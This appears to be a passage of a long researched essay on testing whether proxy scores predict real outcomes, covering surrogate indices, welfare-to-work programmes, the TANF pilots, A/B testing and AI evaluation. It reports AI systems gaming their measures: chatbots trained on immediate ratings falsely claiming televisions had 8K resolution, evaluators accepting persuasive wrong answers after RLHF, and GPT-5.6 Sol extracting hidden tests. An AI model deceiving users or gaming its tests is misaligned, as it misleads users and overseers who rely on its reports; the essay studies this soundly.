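The high ratings have other possible explanations. People may give more thumbs-up ratings to conversations about relationships than to ones about broken code, whatever the assistant says, and flagged conversations are most common when the topic is relationships. Some users may also sincerely want to hand over a decision and be better off for it. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer to the assistant.

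In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't know why. The models changed over that time, but the people who chose to leave ratings may have changed too.

The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of information about what happened after each conversation ended. If a user sends her partner a break-up message that Claude wrote and regrets it a month later, the record contains a finished task and perhaps a thumbs-up. Her regret appears only if she returns to the same conversation and mentions it. A few users did, writing "it wasn't me" about such a message. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures for actual harm are probably too low.

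The figures could also be too high as a measure of what Claude caused. In the conversations that risked distorting beliefs, the most common pattern was a user who sought confirmation and built on it. Some of these people held the belief before the chat and might have found agreement from a friend or an online forum instead. Nobody can tell how many would have acted on the belief anyway without comparing them to similar people who used no chatbot, or used one that disagreed with them.

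## How to test whether a proxy predicts an outcome

To use job placements as a proxy for wellbeing, an agency needs to know whether programmes that raise placements also raise wellbeing. Agencies and developers often defend a score by pointing out that people who do well on it also do well later. For example, employed people are happier on average than unemployed people. But this correlation compares different people, so it doesn't show whether helping someone into a job makes that person happier.

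### Prentice's criterion and the surrogate paradox

Medical researchers face the same problem when a cancer trial would have to run for years before they could compare survival. They often look at tumour size instead. An early measurement used in this way is called a surrogate, and in 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid one. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, write it as

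W ⊥ Y | S, X

where W is the treatment, Y the later outcome, S the surrogate and X a set of traits recorded before treatment. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Once an evaluator knows a person's surrogate and background, learning whether she got the treatment should give no further information about her outcome.

Suppose a person's wellbeing score is 50 points, plus 10 if they have a job and minus 4 if they live under a sanction regime. A programme introduces such a regime and raises employment from 50% to 60%.

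| | Without the programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Share employed | 50% | 60% |
| Wellbeing of employed people | 60 | 56 |
| Wellbeing of people without jobs | 50 | 46 |
| Average wellbeing | 55 | 52 |

The extra jobs raise average wellbeing by 1 point and the regime lowers it by 4, so wellbeing falls by 3 points overall. Employed people score 10 points higher than people without jobs, both with and without the programme. An analyst who knew only that gap and the rise in employment would therefore predict a gain of 1 point. This is the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment raises a surrogate associated with good outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse. Prentice's criterion fails here because employed people score 60 without the programme and 56 with it.

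The criterion can also fail when a programme affects people only through jobs. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that a hidden trait that influences both the surrogate and the outcome is enough to cause this. Suppose there is no sanction regime and jobs do nothing for wellbeing, but cheerful people score 60 and everyone else scores 50. Without the programme, only the cheerful half of the population works. The programme then finds jobs for a fifth of the people without them. Employment again rises from 50% to 60%, and the 10-point gap again predicts a gain of 1 point, but nobody's wellbeing has changed. Average wellbeing among employed people is now 58.3, compared with 60 without the programme, because the new workers are less cheerful.

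### Combining early measurements

A single early measurement usually misses some of what a programme does. Athey and colleagues therefore combine several into a "surrogate index". They start with two datasets. One comes from a trial that recorded the treatment and the early measurements but ended too soon to measure the outcome. The other consists of older records with the early measurements and the outcome, but no information about the treatment.

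1. In the older records, fit a regression that predicts the later outcome from the early measurements and background traits.
2. Use it to predict the outcome of each person in the trial. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's.

The simplest version is to multiply the effect on each early measurement by its regression coefficient and add up the results. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older records, each maths point is associated with $100 more in adult earnings a year and each reading point with $50 more, holding the other score fixed. The estimated effect on earnings is then 4 × $100 + 2 × $50 = $500 a year.

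The estimate is correct under three assumptions:

- Within the trial, treatment is as good as random among people with the same background traits. A lottery guarantees this.
- The early measurements, taken together, satisfy Prentice's criterion.
- People with the same early measurements and traits have the same pattern of later outcomes in the trial as in the older records. Athey and colleagues call this comparability.

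Using several measurements makes the second assumption more plausible. Clicks on informative advertisements may predict purchases well, but clickbait advertisements also attract clicks from people with no interest in the product. Also measuring the time people spend on the seller's website should reduce the prediction error. In the sanction example, an early measure of anxiety might detect harm that employment does not show, as long as the older records also include anxiety and later wellbeing.

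Researchers cannot use the two datasets to check the last two assumptions, because neither contains both the treatment and the later outcome for the same person. The best check is to try the method on a trial whose long-term results are already known.

### The GAIN test

Athey and colleagues did this with Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN), a Californian welfare-to-work programme from the 1980s. They treated Riverside, a jobs-first county, as the trial, with 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in the control group. They used 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego as the older records and ignored which of them had been in the programme. They then tried to predict GAIN's effect on average employment and earnings in Riverside over nine years from only the first few quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare receipt.

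The actual effects were a 6.4-point rise in the employment rate and a $249 rise in quarterly earnings. The table compares the index with simply assuming that the early effect will last.

| Quarters of data used | Employment, early effect (points) | Employment, index (points) | Earnings, early effect | Earnings, index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | $122 | $42 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | $261 | $155 |
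| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | $327 | $239 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | $354 | $249 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 | $322 | $241 |

After six quarters, the simple approach estimates the employment effect at almost twice its true size, because GAIN's effect was largest early and then faded. The index comes very close to the true effect, because the regression reflects how far early employment carried over into later years in the other counties. The earnings result is less informative because the 95% interval for the actual effect, about $86 to $412, also contains all of the simple estimates.

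The prediction is accurate partly because the nine-year average includes the six quarters used to predict it. Those quarters contribute about 2 of the 6.4 points. For the remaining 30 quarters, the figures imply a predicted effect of about 5.0 points and an actual effect of about 5.3, which is still close.

Athey and colleagues could also test the assumptions because they knew the long-term outcomes. With one quarter of data, Prentice's criterion clearly failed, because people in the programme later had an employment rate 5.2 percentage points higher than control group members with the same early records and traits. With six quarters, the difference was 0.4 points and not statistically significant.

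Comparability did worse. With six quarters of data, people in Riverside worked 1.1 points less over the nine years than similar people elsewhere. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, so the counties differed in ways the records don't explain. A gap that is the same for everyone cancels out when the control group's average is subtracted, but a gap that depends on early employment would not.

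The prediction depends on these assumptions. Without Prentice's criterion, six quarters of data are compatible with effects from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Without comparability, the range is from a 7.6-point fall to a 19.4-point rise. Athey and colleagues hope that researchers will build a library of indices that have worked in many trials. That seems the right response, because although one county is a good start, a future programme could differ from GAIN much more than Riverside differed from Los Angeles.

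### Why this worked when JTPA's scores failed

JTPA's early employment measures barely tracked its impacts, which seems to contradict the GAIN result. The main difference is that the GAIN estimate uses a control group to measure the programme's effect on early employment, while a JTPA score was the employment rate of a centre's own clients, including those who would have found work anyway. An agency that calculated a surrogate index for its clients alone, without a control group, would have the same problem.

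The GAIN estimate also used much more data than JTPA, which checked employment at exit and 13 weeks later. Even in GAIN, a single quarter of data was far from enough. JTPA's centres also earned larger budgets for good scores, whereas nobody in Riverside was trying to raise the index because it did not exist yet.

The GAIN test also covers only employment and earnings. A surrogate can be valid for one outcome and useless for another, even in the same trial. If no one's employment status changed after the early measurement in the sanction example, early employment would predict later employment perfectly but still predict the wrong direction for the effect on wellbeing.

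The NEWWS trials allow a rough check of whether a programme's effect on earnings predicts its effect on total family income. Across the ten programmes with income figures, the correlation between the two is about 0.66, or 0.47 without Portland. Earnings were therefore some guide to which programmes did most for income, though not to whether income rose at all. The correlation is probably too high, because earnings are part of income, so any chance error in the earnings estimate also appears in the income estimate.

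I know of no comparable set of trials for wellbeing.

### Asking participants whether a programme helped

An agency could ask its clients whether the programme helped them instead of relying on predictions. *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2006) compares such answers with impacts estimated from the JTPA experiment for different kinds of participant. About 18 months after random assignment, interviewers asked people who had taken part whether the programme had helped them get a job or do better at work.

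The researchers found little relationship between participants' ratings of JTPA and its estimated impacts on their employment and earnings. Young men had the worst estimated impacts on all eight measures of employment and earnings, but the second-highest share of positive ratings among the four main groups. Comparisons of smaller groups showed no consistent pattern. When the researchers assumed that training doesn't change how people rank by earnings, ratings and impacts rose together for adult women, but not reliably for the other main groups. More than half of the people with no earnings during the 18 months studied still said that JTPA had helped.

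The ratings were correlated with other factors. People who had a job when they left the programme were 8 to 13 percentage points more likely to rate it well. So were people whose earnings had risen since before they enrolled, even though earnings often recover without a programme. Participants also tended to rate expensive services, such as classroom training, more highly than help with job searches.

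Smith and colleagues think participants probably judged by such signs because it is hard to imagine what would have happened without the programme. Participants may also have been thinking of benefits the researchers didn't measure, such as better jobs in later years. And the impact estimates for small groups are imprecise, which would hide a modest relationship.

A 1984 experiment by Michael Conway and Michael Ross, which Smith and colleagues describe, makes the first explanation more convincing. Conway and Ross used a lottery to assign students to a three-week study skills course or a waiting list. The course had no significant effect on grades, but the students who took it reported more improvement than the waiting group did. Both groups rated their final skills about the same, but the students who took the course remembered their starting skills as worse than they had rated them at the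 time.

Satisfaction scores can help judge the service itself. Ratings varied a lot between JTPA centres, perhaps because some had friendlier staff or were easier to reach. But a centre that was paid for good ratings could get them by offering costly courses to people who were about to recover anyway. A thumbs-up for a chatbot's answer is even weaker evidence, because it doesn't record whether the user later found the answer helpful.

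### What online companies have learned

Large internet companies can test their proxies far more often than welfare agencies can. They run thousands of A/B tests a year, giving a changed version of a product to randomly chosen users. Most tests last a few weeks, but the companies care whether people still use the product months later.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed at a workshop that short-term and long-term effects are usually in the same direction. In a review of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The early effect on the metric a company cares about is often hard to improve on with a more elaborate predictor.

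The exceptions tend to involve quality. Facebook removed some of its rules against low-quality content for a random group of users. After a month they were seeing about 0.4% more posts and other items, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube made trashy videos less prominent, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months. Relying on the early results would have led to the wrong choice both times. The 95% figure is therefore less reassuring for changes that trade quality for clicks than for ordinary changes.

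The evidence on long-term effects also comes mostly from changes with moderate effects, because companies tend to stop tests early when the results are very good or very bad. Nearly all of it concerns activity or revenue, which may rise while users become worse off.

The workshop participants preferred proxies learned from past experiments to ones learned from ordinary records. In a 21-month test of advertising on the music service Pandora, methods based on ordinary records often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign. But *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that, after the first month, a surrogate index based on such records gave estimates indistinguishable from the actual effect on 18-month revenue. Targeting customers by short-term revenue alone did not detectably improve on existing practice. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes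 a way to account for hidden traits, which ordinary surrogate indices can't handle.

Comparing effects across past experiments can make a proxy look predictive when it isn't. If chance puts a few extra enthusiastic users in the treatment group, both the proxy and the long-term outcome will look better. Many such experiments can produce a strong correlation between the two effects even if none of the changes did anything. One solution is to split each experiment's users in half at random, then compare the effect on the proxy in one half with the effect on the outcome in the other. The true effects are the same in both halves, but the chance differences between treatment and control are independent, so they don't create a false correlation.

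Goodhart's law applies even to well-tested proxies. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds day-7 activity predicts day-60 activity. If the company then sends every user a notification on day 7, day-7 activity will rise without the change in habits that made it a good predictor.

### Testing the scores used for AI systems

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, argues that before developers rely on an automated score to release an AI update without an A/B test, they need to know whether updates that improve the score more also improve results for users more. He calls this trial-level surrogacy, because each update is treated as one trial. Developers often check whether the score agrees with human judges instead, which he argues is the wrong test for this decision.

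Schultzberg proves that Prentice's criterion can hold within every trial without giving trial-level surrogacy. Suppose some updates lengthen a support assistant's replies, which helps customers in half the cases and hurts them in the other half. Reply length could account for the whole effect on customers within each trial, but a developer who knew only that an update lengthened replies could not tell whether it helped. The reverse is also possible. If every update raised the score and the outcome by equal amounts through separate mechanisms, the score would predict the outcome perfectly but fail Prentice's criterion.

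Measurement noise can make a score look like a worse predictor than it is. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the true effects on the score explain 60% of the variation in the true effects on users. Both are measured with noise, so the measured effects on the score explain only 24% of the variation in the measured effects on users. Developers can correct for this if they know how noisy each measurement is.

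Adding more test questions doesn't correct for a biased judge. Suppose an old model answers 70% of questions correctly and a new one 65%. If an AI judge approves 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, the old model scores 69.5% and the new one 65.3%. The measured gap is slightly too small, but the old model still ranks first. If the new model's errors are more persuasive and the judge approves 40% of them, the new model scores 75.8% and appears better. These numbers are invented, but Wen and colleagues found a similar rise after RLHF in the share of wrong answers that human evaluators accepted.

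Results from real products are mixed. Schultzberg applied his method to 183 past interventions by the media company Upworthy and found only a weak relationship between the score and the outcome, although both were measured precisely. Under his rule, all of them would have gone to an A/B test. *A/B Agent* (2026) is more favourable, reporting correlations of up to 0.74 between an AI model's ratings of proposed product strategies and the results of A/B tests.

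*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, reports the most detailed favourable result. It describes a score built to predict how changes to a chatbot would affect user engagement. The team fixed the formula, then compared its predictions with 113 later results from eight A/B tests. They judged it by F1, which combines the share of its predictions that were right with the share of real changes it detected. The score reached 81.1%, compared with 34.3% for the raw output of its underlying model. It never predicted the wrong direction, whereas the raw output did so 31 times. The score worked best when the two versions differed in overall capability, and less well for the finer comparisons developers often have to make.

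This is good evidence that an easily measured score can predict engagement, but engagement is itself a proxy. Fang and colleagues found in their chatbot trial that heavy use is not a sign that users are doing well, so a developer relying on a score that predicted engagement perfectly could still choose the version that was worse for users.

Testing whether a proxy predicts an outcome is difficult partly because people change how they use a system as the system changes. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a benchmark gives every model the same prompts, while in real use the model's answers influence what people ask next. A model that gives vague first answers might do badly with patient users who ask follow-up questions and worse with users who give up, but a test with fixed prompts would not measure either effect.

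A score that passes all these tests can later stop predicting outcomes. A developer that releases high-scoring updates without an A/B test could miss this, because it no longer measures how those updates affect users. Schultzberg recommends A/B testing a random share of them anyway.

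## Designing scores that include later outcomes

An agency with a misleading score can adjust the score for the clients it serves, measure later results, set minimums for other outcomes, audit a sample of cases, or keep a comparison group. All of these take time or money, and most give staff something new to game.

### Adjusting for who is served

A risk-adjusted score is the difference between a client's actual result and the result that a regression predicts for someone like her. On average, each client adds this much to it:

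impact + (true baseline − predicted baseline)

If the predictions were perfect, the bracket would be zero and a centre would gain nothing by favouring easy clients. But suppose the regression gives every woman who has been out of work for two years a 30% chance of finding a job unaided, and an adviser who interviews two of them correctly judges that one has a 50% chance and the other 10%. Enrolling the first woman raises the centre's expected score by 0.2 placements before anyone has helped her, and enrolling the second lowers it by the same amount. The adjustment stops rewarding centres for choosing easy clients by their recorded traits, but centres can still gain by choosing them for motivation or anything else that staff notice and the records omit.

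Staff may also learn to record more problems. If noting a health condition lowers a client's predicted chance of placement from 40% to 25%, the note adds 0.15 of a placement to the centre's adjusted score, so someone has to check the notes. And adjustment lowers the target for a centre whose clients have poor prospects. That is fair to the centre, but an agency may not want to accept worse results for older or disabled people.

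### Later results and floors

A later measure, such as the Work Programme's measure of six months in work, is harder to fake. But providers wait longer for their money, and the result depends more on events they can't control. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the best bonus is smaller when the result is noisier, so a later measure often justifies a weaker incentive.

When the follow-up date is fixed, staff also know when they can stop helping, and JTPA's caseworkers did stop after three months. An agency could instead check each client in one month drawn at random from the two years after enrolment. A client who works for 18 of the 24 months would then have a 75% chance of counting as a success, and staff would have no reason to focus on any particular month. Where wage records are available, the agency can check every quarter instead.

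An agency can set floors for outcomes it wants to protect but not maximise. Under the Workforce Investment Act (WIA), a surplus on placements could offset a shortfall on retention. An agency could prevent this by withholding the whole bonus if retention or children's school attendance falls. Online companies call such measures guardrail metrics.

Floors protect only the outcomes someone thought to list, and they are hard to enforce because measurements are noisy. Suppose a centre surveys 300 families a year and 30% report going short of food. Chance could move that figure by about seven percentage points between years. If the agency penalises any measured rise, it will penalise about half of the centres where nothing has changed. If it acts only on statistically significant rises, it will miss most of the smaller rises. With five independent floors and a 5% false alarm rate on each, a centre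 where nothing has changed has a 23% chance of breaching at least one.

### Auditing random cases

Audits can deter false claims. If a provider earns $1,000 for a false placement and the agency audits 5% of claims at random, lying loses money on average only if the total penalty, including repayment, exceeds $20,000. Auditing 20% of claims lowers that threshold to $5,000 but takes four times as many inspections.

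Audits can also correct a biased score:

corrected score = average proxy score of all cases + average of (audited result − proxy score) in the audited cases

In the earlier example, an AI judge ranked the worse of two models first because it accepted too many of that model's persuasive errors. Suppose experts check 400 random answers from each model, and their results are used to correct the judge's scores. On average, the corrected scores match the true 70% for the old model and 65% for the new one. The margin of error on the difference is about 4.7 points, just small enough to show that the old model is better. Without the judge, the same 800 checks would leave a margin of about 6.5 points, so the judge is still useful if someone measures its errors.

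Checks can also be used in training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained systems on video games and simulated motorway driving with an imperfect reward. A person occasionally looked at a short stretch of the system's behaviour and could replace one bad action with a better one. They report that combining the reward with these corrections gave better results than rival methods, and argue that it works because the reward and the person tend to be wrong in different places. That argument fails if both miss the same problems, as when an auditor approves a caseworker's file without visiting the family and so misses whatever the file omits.

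### Keeping a comparison group

Only a comparison group lets a score exclude results that would have happened anyway. The drawback is that some people go without help, but a programme with too few places already turns people away, and assigning places by lottery changes only who is turned away.

The other drawback of comparison groups is that small ones give imprecise estimates. In a programme with 10,000 applicants, half of whom would find work unaided, holding back 1,000 lets an agency estimate the effect on employment to within about 3.3 percentage points, and holding back 5,000 narrows the margin to 2.0. But a single centre that held back 50 of its 500 applicants would have a margin of about 15 points, which is larger than most programmes' impacts. Comparison groups are therefore better for testing a programme, or its score, every few years than for ranking its centres every quarter.

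### The TANF pilots

The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 lets up to five states drop TANF's participation rate for six years and be judged instead on what happens to parents after they leave the programme. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF) chose five states in November 2024 and cancelled their pilots in March 2025. CLASP's *Cancellation of TANF Pilots Precludes Metrics-Based Innovation in Five States* (2025) objected that the states had already started work with contractors. ACF's new request for proposals, *Fiscal Responsibility Act TANF Pilot Program 2025 Information Collection* (2025), said the agency's priorities differed from those of the previous administration and put more weight on work, personal responsibility and independence from benefits.

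In September 2025 ACF selected Arizona, Iowa, Nebraska, Ohio and Virginia. Their plans vary, according to ACF's *TANF Work Outcomes and Pilots* (2024), a web page since updated. Arizona will look for employers with well-paid vacancies, while Ohio plans intensive case management and a wellbeing assessment for each recipient. The states get no extra federal money. They no longer have to verify and report hours by activity, which should free some staff time, but they must still sanction people who have no good reason for not taking part.

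The planning year ended in September 2026, so the states have only just begun to answer for results. Each has six measures:

| Measure | Chosen by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, second quarter after leaving | Congress | Share of leavers with an unsubsidised job |
| Median earnings, second quarter | Congress | Earnings of leavers who have such a job |
| Median earnings, fourth quarter | Congress | Earnings of leavers who had such a job in the second quarter |
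| Independence from food benefits, fourth quarter | ACF | Share of leavers who earn more than the income limit for food benefits |
| Two further measures | The state, with ACF's approval | For example, credentials, children's school attendance or use of benefits |

The employment measure corrects a serious fault in the caseload credit, which rewards a state for closing cases even when the parents have no work. Suppose 100 parents leave TANF and 60 of them have jobs two quarters later. If the state also closes the cases of 25 more parents, who have no work, because they missed appointments, its employment rate falls from 60% to 48%.

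But the measure covers only people who leave TANF. A state could also raise its rate by discouraging applicants who are unlikely to find work, because they would then never be counted. Since the federal grant is fixed, this would also save the state money. Keeping such people on the rolls would protect the score too, but the state would have to pay for their benefits.

The earnings measures can rise when people lose their jobs, because they count only those who are working. If five leavers earn $2,000, $3,000, $4,000, $5,000 and $6,000 in a quarter, the median is $4,000. If the two lowest earners lose their jobs, the median rises to $5,000. The employment rate would fall, so using both kinds of measure is better than using either alone. A parent who is in training in the second quarter and working by the fourth counts as a failure on employment and drops out of both earnings measures.

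### Whether the new measures bring the caseload back

Congress told the Department of Health and Human Services to add indicators of family stability and wellbeing to the three employment measures. The only added indicator that ACF requires of every state measures independence from food benefits. It compares a parent's earnings with the income limit for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly Food Stamps), which is 130% of the poverty level for most households. Despite its name, it doesn't count who receives food benefits, so a state gains nothing on it by cutting a family off, and the measure does not go back to scoring states by their caseloads.

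Judging success by whether a family's earnings pass a limit creates a threshold. If the limit for a family is $2,800 a month, a mother whose earnings rise from $2,700 to $2,900 counts as a success, but one whose earnings rise from nothing to $2,500 does not. A state short of its target could reach it most easily by concentrating on parents just below the limit.

Some of the optional measures come much closer to counting cases. One is the share of family income that comes from earnings. A mother who earns $1,500 a month and receives $500 in benefits gets 75% of her income from earnings. If the benefits stop, the share rises to 100%, but she has $500 less a month. Another is the average fall in benefit use in the year after leaving, which improves even when families lose benefits they still need. The Congressional Research Service notes that official forecasters expect fewer people to receive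 SNAP after Congress changed it in 2025, so a state that chose this measure could improve its score without doing anything. ACF acknowledges that the measure would have to control for other influences on benefits.

This choice of indicators reflects a disagreement about wellbeing that better data would not settle. Someone who thinks dependence is harmful in itself will count a family's exit from food benefits as progress, while someone who cares whether the children eat will want to know what replaced the benefits.

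None of the four required measures would detect the kind of distress that the British studies of lone parents and Universal Credit found. States may propose a health measure, but ACF will not accept self-reported health. This restriction makes it harder for staff to coach people's answers, but it also rules out the questionnaires that the British studies relied on.

*Considerations for Identifying Performance Measures in TANF Pilot Programs* (Lyskawa, Moore and colleagues, 2025) advises states to choose measures that fit the programme's goals, are easy to interpret, use data the state can feasibly collect and accurately reflect participants' outcomes. These criteria are sensible, but a measure could meet all four and still be easy to game or mostly count outcomes that would have happened without the programme.

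### What the pilots can show

ACF's *Supporting Pilot Program Outcomes, Research and Technical Assistance in TANF (Project SUPPORTT)* (2026) describes a plan to compare people who left TANF before October 2025 with people who leave after September 2026. Researchers will use wage records and a survey of about 3,000 leavers, taken a year after each person left. The survey covers health, housing and missed meals, so the evaluation should show more about wellbeing than the required scores do.

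There is no random assignment, and the pilots may change who leaves. A state that stopped closing those 25 cases over missed appointments would raise its leavers' employment rate from 48% to 60%, even if no more people found work. A recession or the changes to SNAP could also make the two groups differ. Researchers can adjust for recorded traits, but this has the same limits as any risk adjustment.

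The survey also has only 600 respondents in each state. If half come from each period, chance alone could change a state's measured employment rate by about eight percentage points between periods. Across all five states, the margin is closer to four points. The wage records should give more precise results for jobs and earnings.

The results will be slow to arrive. For a parent who leaves in November 2026, the fourth quarter after exit is the last three months of 2027. Mathematica, the research firm running the evaluation, expects to publish its first report in 2028, and it will cover only planning and the first year. Congress may act before the results are in. The Congressional Research Service describes a bill that would replace the participation rate with employment outcomes in every state and impose a work requirement directly on most adult recipients. The Service also warns that past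 outcome measures have produced unintended behaviour too.

Following people for longer also intrudes on their privacy. States must send ACF the Social Security number of every work-eligible person who leaves, so the agency can match it to a national wage database. Former recipients can refuse the survey or skip questions, and a federal certificate helps the researchers keep answers confidential. But no one would have collected the data on missed meals and mental illness if the agency judged itself on hours of attendance.

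### Predicting a delayed result from an early one

AI developers face the same delay, and they usually update their systems much more often than a welfare agency changes its rules. *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (Mann, Gowal and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a shop that wants to recommend ebooks that customers will finish within 90 days. If the shop waits 90 days to learn about each new book, it may make many recommendations without feedback. But it can see within a day how far a buyer has read.

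The solution from Mann and colleagues is to split the forecast in two. One model predicts the early reading from the book and the customer, and the shop can update it every day. Another predicts finishing from the early reading, and the shop can train it on old books:

chance of finishing = sum over each level of early reading of (chance of that level for this book) × (chance of finishing from that level)

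Suppose 40% of a new book's buyers read a third of it on the first day. Among older books, 60% of buyers who read that much on the first day finish, compared with 10% of other buyers. The shop can then forecast that 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 30% of the new book's buyers will finish it, 89 days before the actual figure is available.

Suppose a forecaster makes predictions about *N* books and each outcome arrives *D* predictions later. If the forecaster waits for the outcome, its worst-case loss from slow learning grows with *D* × *N*. If it uses the two-step method, that loss grows with *D* + *N*. For 1,000 books and a delay of 10,000 predictions, these are 10 million and 11,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The two-step method's advantage is largest when a new book suddenly becomes popular and shrinks if requests for all books arrive in a steady random mix.

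The method assumes that the book affects finishing only through early reading, which is much like Prentice's criterion. A thriller with a gripping opening and a dull middle would violate this assumption. Mann and colleagues therefore added a correction for each item that the system learns as real outcomes come in. In tests on activity in software projects and on engagement with items from an online marketplace, the corrected version did better than both the plain two-step method and waiting for the outcome. In a simulation where the early signal was pure noise, the uncorrected version usually did much worse than waiting.

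The correction protects against a weak proxy, but only after a delay. If publishers learn that the shop promotes books with fast first days, they can commission stronger openings and sell for nearly three months before the first 90-day results come in.

### Rating advice after its simulated consequences

Predicting a delayed outcome is harder when the system can influence the person making the prediction. A user who rates a chatbot's advice at once is rating what she expects to happen, and the advice itself has shaped her expectations. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed showing the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In their main task, a chatbot advises shoppers:

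1. The shopper has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the shopper has to ask about them.
2. After the conversation, the shopper picks a product or buys nothing.
3. A second model, the simulator, reveals whether the purchase met the requirement.
4. The evaluator compares two such episodes and picks the better one. The chatbot then trains on these choices.

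In ordinary RLHF, the evaluator would compare the conversations without step 3, so a chatbot could score well by raising false hopes. With step 3, raising false hopes would not improve its score, because the simulator never sees the conversation and the chatbot's claims can't bias the simulation. This should also discourage answers like the false flight confirmation in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

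Liang and colleagues scored the true value of each purchase as −1 if it missed the requirement, 0 if the shopper bought nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable item divided by the price paid. Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true value fell below zero. One chatbot falsely described two televisions as having 8K resolution. Under hindsight feedback, satisfaction and true value rose together. The patterns were similar for restaurant recommendations and online course advice.

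All of the training feedback came from Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that played both the shopper and the simulator. Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people. The participants asked about products, made a choice and rated the service, then rated it again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
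|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the usual rating would have seen no meaningful difference between the chatbots. This is strong evidence against immediate ratings in this setting, although the study used only ten shopping scenarios and assigned participants their requirements. Hindsight training also helped somewhat outside shopping. On one benchmark's tests for made-up information, the model averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback, and 0.50 after hindsight training. Hindsight training hardly changed the model's tendency to agree with users.

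The simulator here only had to check whether a product had a listed feature. It is far harder to simulate what happens after someone follows tax advice or sends a break-up message that a chatbot wrote. Liang and colleagues argue that a chatbot has no incentive to distort an inaccurate simulator, because the chatbot's words don't reach the simulator. This rules out persuasion, but the chatbot can still learn to recommend whatever the simulator overrates. If the simulated televisions never break down, training will favour cheap, unreliable ones. Hindsight simulation avoids the wait for real outcomes and the privacy problem of tracking real users, but it introduces a new proxy that somebody has to check against reality.

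### Withholding the final evaluation

Developers can also let a system use a proxy while it works, then judge the finished result by a better measure that the system never sees. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (Samanta, Efroni and colleagues, October 2026) applies this arrangement to AI agents that do research. One part of the agent reads the record of past experiments and decides what to investigate next or whether to stop. Another part carries out the investigation and adds the results to the record.

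While the agent works, it gets proxy scores between 0 and 1, and training rewards only improvements on its best score so far. If the scores run 0.40, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.70, the rewards are 0.15, 0 and 0.15. Training doesn't penalize failed experiments, so the agent can test ideas that may not work. After it submits its final answer, a separate "gold" evaluation determines whether it succeeded. The proxy is easy to run repeatedly, while a gold evaluation in real research might require an experiment on living animals.

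Samanta and colleagues trained the part of the agent that chooses investigations, either on the proxy or on final success, and compared it with the untrained version. The table shows gold results for their main training method. The first three rows show tasks solved out of 100, and the last shows wins in 100 paired comparisons with the untrained agent.

| Kind of research | Untrained | Trained on the proxy | Trained on final success |
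|---|---|---|---|
| Finding formulas that fit data | 50 | 60 | 65 |
| Discovering physical laws | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Working out causal networks | 76 | 48 | 56 |
| Improving neural networks (wins) | n/a | 58 | 49 |

Training on the proxy gave better gold results in three of the four areas, but with 100 tasks each, none of those gains is clearly larger than chance. On causal networks, the number of tasks solved fell from 76 to 48, a drop that is clearly larger than chance. The proxy probably isn't the only cause, because training on final success also hurt results there, and an agent trained on the same proxy with a different method solved 84. A single agent trained on the proxy in the other three areas also solved 84 of the causal tasks, and Samanta and colleagues report that it beat the untrained agent in all four areas. A team that tracked only the proxy might not have known which of these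 agents to keep.

The design depends on the gold evaluation staying hidden, and METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden tests. Samanta and colleagues leave open how closely the proxy must agree with the gold measure before training on it is safe. They mention that a more complicated formula can score better on the proxy but make worse predictions outside the data.

Even a perfectly hidden evaluation becomes less reliable with repeated use. Each time developers compare several trained agents on it and keep the best, they select partly for quality and partly for luck on those particular tasks, much as best-of-n sampling selects for errors in a reward model. They can slow this decline by checking the gold results rarely and replacing the tasks, but new tasks require more of the expensive measurement that the proxy was meant to avoid.
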